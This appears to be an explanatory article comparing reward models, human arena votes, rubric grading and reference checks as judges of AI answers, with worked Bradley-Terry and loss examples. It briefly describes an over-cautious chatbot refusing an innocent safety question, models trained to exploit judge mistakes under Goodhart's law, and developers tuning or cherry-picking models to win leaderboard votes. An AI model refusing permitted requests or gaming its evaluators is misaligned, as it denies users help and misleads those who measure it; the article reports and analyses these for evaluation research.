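# Reward models as judges of AI outputs, compared with human votes, rubrics and reference checks

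## Four ways to judge an AI answer

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers train it on records of which of two answers people preferred, so that a higher number should go with an answer people would prefer. It was originally used to train chatbots. The reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and the training procedure shifts the chatbot towards the kind of answer that scores well. The same score can also be used to judge a finished model, including in safety tests. The alternatives are to ask people to choose between answers, grade answers against a written list of criteria, or compare them with a known correct answer.

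A multiple-choice test needs no judge, because a few lines of code can compare the model's letter with the key. An open question has many good answers in many wordings, and Gehrmann (2025) notes in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that no single objective number captures the quality of generated text. For years researchers relied on counting words. ROUGE, a common measure of this kind, calculates how much of a human-written reference text appears in the model's text. Gehrmann reports that on SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgements on summaries, a ROUGE score correlated at only 0.13 with people's verdicts on whether a summary was faithful to its article, against 0.59 for a model trained on such verdicts. A summary can reuse nearly every word of its source and still reverse the meaning, so a person or a model has to read it.

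### An invented example

A user asks a chatbot which household cleaning products one must never mix. Four answers come back.

- Answer A is a flat refusal to discuss dangerous chemicals.
- Answer B warns that some products react badly together and advises reading the label. It names no products.
- Answer C is a plain, correct list: bleach with ammonia, bleach with vinegar or any other acid, hydrogen peroxide with vinegar.
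- Answer D is longer and warmer than C, with neat headings and a kind word about keeping the family safe, but it calls bleach and vinegar a safe mixture. In reality the two give off chlorine gas.

The question is innocent, but a list of mixtures to avoid is also a list of ways to make toxic gas, so an over-cautious chatbot might give answer A or B. Researchers call an answer like B partial compliance, which means responding to a sensitive request with general information, without usable detail or an open refusal.

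A judge could be measuring any of several qualities here. Correctness is whether the statements are true. Instruction following is whether the answer does what the prompt asked, in this case name products. Helpfulness is how much the answer benefits the person who asked. Style covers length, tone and layout. Harmlessness is whether acting on the answer is unlikely to harm anyone.

A and B differ slightly in helpfulness. B and C are both true, but C follows the instructions better because only it names products. C also follows the instructions better than A and is much more helpful. C and D are the hard pair to judge, because C is correct but D has better style. C is also less harmful, since a reader who trusts D may breathe chlorine. A, a refusal, is less harmful than D but follows the instructions less well. The same is true of B, which is also correct, unlike D.

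Some judging schemes score such qualities separately, as *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) does with helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Others ask for a single overall choice, which on its own doesn't show why an answer was preferred. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people who compared two answers also gave a reason for each choice: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or "other".

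### The four methods

A human vote is a person's choice between two answers to the same prompt. Some interfaces also allow a tie or ask how strong the preference is. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with such votes, Nathan Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the other one. In *Lecture 7* of the accompanying course, he estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more. Simpler labels are cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at about 8 cents each. Experts charge much more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours.

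A reward model replaces the human voter with a network trained on human votes. It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a preference score. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe it as a proxy for human preferences. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer. A score of 2.3 for answer C therefore means little without a score for answer D to compare it with. Once the network is trained, each score costs very little. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), a learned scorer cost between $0.06 and $0.73 per thousand items, while a frontier language model prompted to do the same work cost $10.70 to $27.20. That scorer looks for wrong steps in the work of AI agents (models that carry out tasks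 over many steps) and does not predict preferences, so the figures are only a guide to the order of magnitude of a reward model's cost.

Rubric grading starts from a written list of criteria, often weighted. The grader reads the prompt and the answer and marks each criterion, and a fixed rule turns the marks into a total. The rubric in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) covers correctness, instruction following, relevance and completeness, clarity, and writing constraints, with a score from 0 to 100 and a description of what each range means. For the cleaning question, a rubric might award points for naming bleach with ammonia and deduct many more for calling any dangerous mixture safe. The rubric's writer decides what matters before seeing an answer, and the grader only checks whether the answer has it. The grader may be a person but is often an LLM judge, a general language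 model prompted to grade or compare answers. Grading with an LLM judge costs roughly as much as a model call, which is under a cent by Lambert's estimate for AI feedback and one to three cents for the frontier judge in the agent comparison. Using a separate call for each criterion multiplies that cost.

A reference check judges an answer against a standard fixed in advance, such as a correct answer, a source text or a program test. A program decides when the match is exact. Lambert gives the example of a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g, which code can verify at almost no cost. Free text usually needs an LLM judge. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, reports a cost of about 0.4 cents a question with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge. The result is a match or a mismatch, or the share of points matched. For the cleaning question, the reference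 could be a poison-control centre's list, and D would fail on bleach and vinegar however friendly its tone. Somebody has to prepare the reference first, and many questions have no agreed reference.

The LLM judge is a grader used in several of these methods, not a fifth method. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) list its inputs as the text to evaluate, the criteria, a choice between scoring answers individually or comparing them, and optionally a reference. It imitates a human vote when given two answers and no further guidance, grades against a rubric when given a list of criteria, and does a reference check when given an answer key.

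### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it repeats a judgement, and valid if it measures what its users meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues connect poor reliability with random error and poor validity with systematic error. Averaging over many repeats reduces random error but not systematic error.

People are only moderately reliable judges. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, with 73.9% agreement where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. The sample is small, and half of the answers drew on the participants' personal details, so the result may not apply to ordinary questions.

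LLM judges also give inconsistent verdicts when they judge the same answers repeatedly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict, and it took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose pairs of nearly equal quality, so verdicts might well be more consistent on easier pairs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found less consistency in a different set of judges. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human votes on pairs of answers, the most consistent model gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

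A standard reward model largely avoids this problem because it gives the same text the same score every time, apart from rounding differences. But if it wrongly scores D above C, it will repeat that mistake every time.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM judges on whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed the substance, for instance by turning "may improve" into "substantially improves", and human annotators had confirmed which way the verdict should move. When all the judges were set to a similarly high level of steadiness, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the substantive ones. The difference between C and D is much like one of these substantive edits. Apart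 from the headings and warmth, they differ by a word or two about whether a mixture is safe.

A judge can work well and still give wrong results if it is asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge whose users wanted to count false assertions by AI agents. The judge counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, so when an agent reported a colleague's mistake, the judge counted the mistake against the agent that reported it. Three capable models reproduced the failure under the same scoring, which suggests that a better judge would not have helped.

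Agreement with human votes doesn't prove that a judge evaluates answers well, either. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that uses only surface form, and it reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore match those votes fairly well while assessing little besides surface form. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the field that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from AI models has low noise and high bias. The MT-Bench result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that human data has low bias.

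### Training a model and testing one

Gehrmann argues that reward models and the metrics researchers use in testing are closely related, since both take in generated text and return a measure of its quality. But in training, the score is used to change the model. Zhong and colleagues add that reward models can also be used to choose training data and to rank several answers when the model is in use. The simplest form of this ranking, best-of-N, samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In testing, researchers report the score and leave the model unchanged. OpenAI, for example, describes grading its models against defined criteria on fixed sets of tasks and tracking the results from one generation to the next. Comparing generations this way also requires the judge to stay the same.

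A judge's mistake has different consequences in testing and in training. If a judge wrongly scores D above C in a test, the result is one wrong figure, which a second judge may expose. In training, the same mistake rewards the model for writing answers like D, so it learns to write more of them, including on prompts nobody will check. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gehrmann describes an early case in which systems trained on word-overlap scores learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. The judge used to train a model is therefore a poor choice for testing it, because training has already pushed the answers towards whatever that judge scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

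Price is another difference between using a judge for testing and using one for training. *OSReward* (2026) compares judges for AI agents that operate computers. On the hard part of its test set, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7% accuracy, and judging the full set once cost about $100. GPT-5.5 reached 67.3% at $45, and the best judge under $3 reached 57.0%. A team can pay these sums for a test, but a training run calls its judge millions of times, which is why *OSReward* also trains its own reward model. Reward models can also be faster. In the agent comparison, the learned scorer typically answered in about 0.3 seconds, and the prompted language model in 7 to 10. Price and speed are good reasons to train with a reward model, but they don't show whether its scores are valid enough for testing.

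| Method | What goes in | Who or what decides | What comes out | Rough cost per judgement, set-up excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human vote | A prompt and two answers | A person | A choice, sometimes a tie or a strength of preference | $1 to $10 or more; higher for experts |
| Reward-model score | A prompt and one answer | A network trained on human preferences | One number, to set beside another answer's number | Probably under a tenth of a cent |
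| Rubric grading | A prompt, an answer and a list of criteria | An LLM judge or a person | A mark per criterion and a total | From under a cent to about three cents with an LLM judge |
| Reference check | An answer and a fixed reference | A program, an LLM judge or a person | A match or mismatch, or a share of points matched | Almost nothing by program; about 0.4 cents with an LLM judge |

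## Human votes and how they become scores

The best-known collection of human votes on AI answers comes from Arena, a public website first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side without naming them. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote, so visitors can't choose a model for its reputation. On 22 November, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) drew on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models.

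LMArena excludes some votes from its scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), a filter for very common prompts removes around 10% of votes, and another removes conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering (under 4%). Since September 2025 the site has also excluded voters whose choices look arbitrary. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a correction introduced in May 2026. The site had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models, and the resulting votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them when it calculates scores.

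### The Bradley–Terry formula

Models meet different opponents, so a simple count of wins would be unfair. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each model a strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give 50%. If A is ahead by 0.5, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.61), or about 62%. If A is ahead by 2, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.14), or about 88%. Adding 10 to every strength does not change the percentages, because the formula uses only the differences between strengths.

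The strengths come from a logistic regression, a standard way of fitting yes-or-no outcomes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that each vote becomes a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right, and a record of whether the left one won. The regression then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. With only two models, A and B, if A wins 62 votes out of 100, its lead is the natural logarithm of 62/38, about 0.49.

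With more models, the fit has to balance all the pairs at once. Suppose A is 0.5 ahead of B, and B is 1.5 ahead of C. Then A is 2 ahead of C, and the formula predicts that A wins 88% of votes against C, even if no one has ever compared the two. This is useful for a site with 427 models, which make over 90,000 possible pairs.

Arena publishes the strengths on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A lead of 0.5 in strength is about 87 points. On 22 November the top model had 1,527 points, the second 1,520 and the tenth 1,501. Under the formula, the leader would win about 51% of votes against the second model and 54% against the tenth. The order at the top is therefore a weak guide to which answer a given user would prefer.

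Small gaps also make a ranking easier to skew. A developer can test many versions privately and release the one that scored best, whose score may be partly due to luck. Arena estimates this advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is more than the current gap between first and second place, though Arena argues that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Developers can also tune a model to win votes. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference.

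### When voters want different things

Bradley–Terry gives each model a single strength score that applies to all voters and prompts. This works if people differ at random around a common opinion, but it can mislead if groups of people want different things.

If half the voters like short answers and choose a terse model over a wordy one 90% of the time, while the other half choose the wordy one 90% of the time, the votes split evenly. The two models get the same score, even though almost every voter prefers one of them. If the share of voters who like short answers rises to 70%, the terse model wins 66% of votes and takes a clear lead, although neither model has changed.

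Votes on three models can form a cycle. Suppose a third of voters rank them A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The regression would give all three models the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they met one particular user's wishes. Human raters gave both kinds of answer at least 4.3 out of 5 on average for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's own criteria, the suitable answers averaged over 4.8 and the others under 1.5. The best judge, which had no information about the user, chose the suitable answer at most 76% of the time, and those choices would be wrong for a user with the opposite wishes.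 The 76% may also overstate how well the judge recognized what the user wanted, because the unsuitable answers were slightly weaker in general quality.

Arena publishes separate rankings for fields such as law and medicine, and one for expert-level prompts. These rankings help when the best model depends on the subject, but not when two people ask the same question and want different answers.

### Better than the other answer, or good enough?

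A vote for C over D doesn't show that C is good. A tie is also hard to interpret because, as Arena points out, both answers may be strong or both may be weak. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions what a draw means in arena-style voting, where it normally changes both models' ratings. The "both are bad" button records an absolute judgment, but people's standards for using it have changed.

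Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes on models whose versions stayed fixed from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The rise remained after controlling for prompt language, content and difficulty. The same voters also chose this option more often over time, although the data identify voters only by network address, which several people can share.

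Relative choices were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. A test in which people judge whether an answer is acceptable may therefore show a decline in a model that hasn't changed. Researchers can correct for this drift by having people judge the same reference answers in each period. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu adjusted for each month's drift, which they estimated from other models' pairs, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

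### Style control

Presentation also affects how people vote, and a model can gain a lot of votes by writing more. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues found that a rule based only on length matched 59.8% of 2024 Arena votes on hard prompts. The best combination of LLM judges matched 68.6%, only 8.8 points more.

Style control is meant to separate this effect from the rest of a model's score. Li and his co-authors add four measurements to the regression: the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. They divide the difference in length by the total length of the two answers, so 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The regression estimates a weight for each style feature together with the models' strengths.

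In an invented example, model A leads by 0.5 in the ordinary ranking, and its answers are longer by an average of 0.2 on this measure. If the regression gives length a weight of 1, length accounts for 0.2 of the lead. With the remaining 0.3, A would win about 57% of votes against an equally long answer, down from 62%.

When LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, introduced style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama reached third. Li and colleagues found that length had the largest effect and formatting a much smaller one. These results are more than two years old, and current models may well move by different amounts.

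Style affected votes differently for search answers, so in August 2025 LMArena made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for them. LMArena has also tried controlling for emotional tone. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

Style control could penalise a model for being thorough when it adjusts for length. Longer answers are sometimes better because they explain more, and a regression on past votes can't fully separate the value of the explanation from the appeal of its length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials.

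### How often people agree

No judge can match human votes perfectly if people disagree with one another. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the probability that two different, randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. If ties don't count, two judges who guess at random will agree 50% of the time, so 60% agreement is close to chance.

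*Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper about the site, compared visitors' votes with experts' verdicts on the same two sets of answer pairs. Experts agreed with each other on 79.4% of pairs in one set and 89.8% in the other, while visitors agreed with experts on 72% to 83%. Experts disagreed mostly on prompts without a right answer. Visitors did somewhat worse mainly because they made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The pairs compared GPT-4-Turbo with much weaker models, so agreement is probably lower when today's top models are compared with each other.

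Agreement rates between voters also need careful interpretation when they are used as a ceiling for other judges. Suppose two voters agree 80% of the time, and a perfect judge always picks the answer that most people prefer. How often would that judge agree with a single voter?

- If every pair of answers splits voters 89 to 11, two voters agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), and the perfect judge matches 89% of votes.
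- If voters are unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 80% of the time, but the perfect judge matches only 80% of votes.

A judge can therefore match at most 80% to 89% of single votes, depending on how the voters' disagreement is spread across pairs. One that matches 85% could be nearly perfect, or could be reproducing the quirks of those particular voters. Collecting several votes on each pair would help distinguish these cases.

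### Do people have the preferences they report?

All of this assumes that voters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that voters often have none. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains chatbots on human preferences.

The argument starts from survey research. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when researchers repeated political questions months later. Other studies found that people often construct a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. Describing a "90% survival rate" as a "10% mortality rate", for instance, can change what people choose. Ghafouri and his co-authors accept that people usually have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they are more doubtful about judgements of harm, political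 neutrality or emotional support.

Their main evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent and examined 281 cases in which one person rated both prompts. In 70.8% of cases the ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request to manipulate boron levels and suppress the automatic shutdown.

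Less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the inconsistency were only random noise.

However, three pairs of prompts is a small sample, and some raters may have seen a real difference between the wordings. The link between consistency and severity could also be partly an artefact, since anyone who gives almost every prompt 100 will look consistent. Raters also scored prompts on a scale, which may be less stable than choosing between two answers. The Arena data showed such a contrast over time, but didn't cover rewording.

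The best reply to the argument is that a single unreliable vote matters little when there are many votes. If each voter independently has a 62% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority of 25 voters will choose it about 90% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 99% of the time. Even a preference constructed on the spot can carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth recording.

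Averaging votes doesn't remove systematic error. If a wording makes most people see a request as harmless, more votes on that wording will confirm the mistake. Showing different wordings to different raters would help, because some of the wording effects would cancel out. Experts help with factual questions, since they catch errors that other voters miss. They help less with contested values, where they may not have a settled opinion either.

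### How votes would treat answers C and D

In the cleaning example, votes would reflect D's warmth and layout well, because any reader can see them. They would reflect its mistake about bleach and vinegar only if enough voters knew some chemistry or looked it up.

Suppose 30% of voters know that the mixture gives off chlorine and choose C, while everyone else chooses D. D then wins 70% of votes, a lead of 0.85 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Adding more voters of the same kind would make that figure more precise, but D would still lead. Style control might reduce the lead by adjusting for D's length and headings, but it doesn't detect false statements. A panel of chemists would probably prefer C.

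As a partial remedy, Arena introduced a ranking in July 2026 that combines votes with factual accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena says the system extracts checkable claims from a sample of answers, and search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer whose claims have the higher average likelihood wins the comparison, and these results have a default weight of 25% in the combined ranking. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality and their popularity with voters, and most of the top models lost points as the weight on factuality increased.

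C would probably beat D on this measure, but perhaps not by much. If D made ten claims and only the one about vinegar was false, it would average about 90% against C's 100%. D would get the same 90% if its one mistake were about who first made bleach, because the average counts dangerous and harmless mistakes equally.

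## How a reward model is trained and what its score means

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, which converts each token of a text into a long list of numbers. The model's final layer uses that list to predict the next token. Developers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, starts with Llama 3.3 70B and uses the new layer to turn the list for the last token of the answer into a score. By that token, the network has processed the whole prompt and answer, so the score can depend on both.

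Before training, a reward model's scores are meaningless. The network learns from records that each contain a prompt, the answer people chose and the answer they rejected. Some records may do more harm than good. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) discarded 40% of their 80,000 examples before training. They removed the ones that small networks could predict most easily from surface measurements of the text, because a reward model might learn shortcuts from them.

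### The preference loss

Training needs a measure of how wrong the current scores are, called a loss. For one record it is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to answers instead of chatbots. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

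To illustrate one update, suppose a reward model uses only two numbers, one for how accurate an answer is and one for how warm it sounds. In the cleaning example, a chemist chose answer C (the correct list) over answer D (friendly, but wrong about bleach and vinegar). C gets 1 for accuracy and 0 for warmth, while D gets 0 and 1. The score is a weighted sum, with starting weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 1.5 for warmth.

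1. C scores 1.0 and D scores 1.5. The difference is −0.5, so the model gives the chemist's choice a probability of 38%. The loss is 0.97.
2. The size of the correction is the missing probability, 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. It pushes up the weight on accuracy, where C is higher, and pushes down the weight on warmth, where D is higher.
3. With a step size of 0.5, each weight moves by 0.31. Accuracy now has a weight of 1.31 and warmth 1.19.
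4. C scores 1.31 and D scores 1.19. The probability of the chemist's choice is 53%, and the loss is 0.63.

A real network adjusts billions of weights in the same way. The update also lowers the scores of other warm answers, so the network can learn something general from single comparisons. But the network learns equally well from bad choices. If a voter who knew no chemistry had chosen D, the weight on warmth would have risen to 1.69. If most voters choose D, the loss is lowest when D scores higher, so a perfectly trained reward model would score D higher even though it is the worse answer.

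### A free constant for every prompt

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x:

[r(x, chosen) + c(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + c(x)] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The constant cancels, so the loss is the same even if the constant is 3 for one prompt and −50 for another. The problem can't be detected from the training data.

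Arena's ratings have a milder form of this problem. All its chatbots are linked by comparisons, so the only arbitrary part is a single constant added to every score. Statisticians set this constant by convention, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero. A reward model has a separate constant for each prompt, because nobody compares an answer about bleach with an answer about tax law. There are also few comparisons per answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that chess has far more games than players, while preference data has about as many "players" (each a prompt with an answer) as "games" (comparisons).

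The constants depend on what the network happens to learn, and they can be large. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores was between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, the share was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for human ratings of the same answers. Two Claude models prompted to give ratings had shares of 46% and 50%, so pairwise training can't be the only cause.

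Subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers can make the selected answers worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on the older HelpSteer data, where some prompts had better answers than others, by keeping the top 30% of answers by score. Answers selected by raw score had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. When the researchers first subtracted the average score of separate reference answers to each prompt, the selected answers' average rating was 0.07 to 0.33 points lower. Raw scores therefore contain some useful information about which prompts have good answers, even though the preference loss doesn't require it.

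The constant makes an average score hard to interpret. If one chatbot averages 2.1 on cooking questions and another averages 0.4 on legal questions, the whole gap could come from the constants. If both chatbots had answered the same prompts, the constants would cancel and a gap of 1.7 would be meaningful.

A fixed pass mark has the same weakness. With a pass mark of 1, D might pass while a sound answer about tax law fails. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a pass mark that accepted 30% of answers in one half of HelpSteer. It accepted 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of that increase may be because HelpSteer2 has better answers. When they instead set the pass mark to limit the share of poorly rated answers among those accepted, that share stayed within five percentage points for four of the six models.

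### Turning scores into test results

To estimate a win rate against a baseline, the tester needs a fixed baseline answer to every prompt, for instance from the previous version of the chatbot. The reward model scores both answers, and any constant added to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference is the logarithm of the predicted odds of winning. If the new answer scores 0.4 higher than the baseline, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 60%.

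How the tester summarizes these differences matters a lot. Suppose a new chatbot scores 0.2 higher than the baseline on nine prompts and 4 lower on the tenth. It wins on 90% of prompts, but its average predicted chance of winning is only 50%, and its average score is 0.22 lower than the baseline's. The tenth prompt may be the one with the dangerous answer, so it's worth reading the big losses whichever figure is reported. The choice of baseline matters too, because almost any chatbot will beat a very weak one.

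**Best-of-N** requires several answers to each prompt, and the constant again makes no difference. It also requires another way to check the selected answer, because if all the answers are bad, the highest-scoring one is bad too. The result reflects the chatbot and the reward model together. If users normally see the chatbot's first answer, best-of-N will probably make the chatbot look better than it is.

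**A tuned threshold** requires labelled answers of the same kind as those in the test. Suppose a team has 500 answers that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable, and it wants at most 5% of the answers that pass to be unacceptable. It can look for the lowest pass mark that achieves this on half of the answers, then check it on the other half. The HelpSteer result suggests repeating this for every new set of prompts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also recommends recording thresholds and any rescaling with the reward model's version, because a new version can use a different scale.

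**Ranking for review.** A team that can read only 200 of 10,000 answers might start with the lowest scores. This needs less precision than a pass mark but requires reviewers, and the constants may put all the answers to some prompts at the top of the review list. If the answers come in pairs, the team can send reviewers the pairs with the smallest score gaps. In *WildReward* (2026), about half the pairs had a gap above 0.2, and the reward model was right on 87% of those. Reviewers who see only the close pairs will miss mistakes with large gaps, such as D scoring far above C, so they should also read a random sample of the other pairs.

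### Types of reward model

The simplest type of reward model gives an answer one score and learns from pairs of answers. A multi-attribute model gives separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and usually learns from people's ratings of individual answers. An answer could then score high for helpfulness and low for correctness. A user who needs a single number must choose weights for the scores, though some models learn these too. Zhong and colleagues describe one with an extra layer that changes the weights to suit the task.

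Training on ratings also limits the free constant. If a network must predict an answer's rating of 3 out of 4, adding 50 to its score makes the prediction much worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical small networks with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At the larger size, the networks with the target selected answers rated 0.118 points higher across prompts, although those without it were slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). A benchmark that only compares answers to the same prompt would have favoured the networks that were worse at selecting across prompts.

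Training on ratings may also produce better reward models than Bradley–Terry training. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found a large advantage across a range of starting models, though a much smaller one with the stronger models. However, ratings depend on people using the scale consistently.

A generative reward model writes text before giving a verdict. It is much like an LLM judge, except that developers have trained it on preference data. Some of these models write a score for each answer, while others compare two answers and end with a letter for the better one. *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains that the log-probability the model assigns to that letter can serve as the score. This score applies only to that comparison, so it doesn't measure how good an answer is on its own.

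Reasoning takes more computation, because the model has to write a page of text, whereas a single-score model only processes the answer once. It also depends on a suitable starting model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that generative training failed with Llama 3.3 70B and worked only after a switch to a model already trained to reason. And a model that ranks answers better doesn't always produce better scores for training. In *RRC* (2026), generative models were much better than single-score models at ranking answers, but most of the advantage disappeared when their verdict probabilities were used as scores to train a chatbot.

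A chatbot trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also serve as an implicit reward model. DPO trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate scoring network, and the chatbot's probabilities for an answer can be used as a score. Zhong and colleagues report that these scores are generally worse than those of a dedicated reward model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

Mahan and colleagues compared these approaches in 2024, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model each time. They trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs labeled by an AI model. They tested on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback and on RewardBench, a separate collection of pairs on chat, reasoning and safety.

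Their best generative model was trained on its own reasoning, by writing several assessments of each pair and favouring the ones that ended in the right verdict. It reached 73.9% on UltraFeedback, about the same as the single-score model's 73% to 74%. On RewardBench it reached 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for the best trained model that didn't reason. The gap was larger on safety prompts, at 91.0% against 81.8%.

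The differences were larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset covering mathematics, code and logic. The single-score model got about 94% of held-out pairs right but did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The generative model got 90.2% of the held-out pairs and 87.2% of the reasoning questions right. Its results used a majority vote over 32 attempts, so some of its advantage came from extra computation.

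In a newer comparison by Lee and colleagues, all the models started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the same preference data. For familiar test data, they reported Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For unfamiliar data, they used RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content despite differences in style, and the correctness part of *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE).

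| Type of model | Familiar data (Kendall's τ) | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.673 | 75.7% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Generative, before preference training | 0.497 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Generative, after preference training | 0.588 | 81.3% | 75.9% | 64.0% |
| Single score after written reasoning | 0.712 | 82.8% | 81.3% | 72.1% |

The 2024 pattern holds on RM-Bench, particularly on the hard pairs, where style is most misleading, but not on PPE Correctness. The trained generative model came last on that benchmark, behind even its untrained version, so preference training seems to have made it somewhat worse at recognising correct answers.

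Lee and colleagues' design did best in all four columns. A language model writes an assessment, then a scoring network reads it alongside the answers and produces the scores. The two parts train together, so the language model is rewarded for assessments that help the scoring network predict people's rankings. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small gaps are uncertain.

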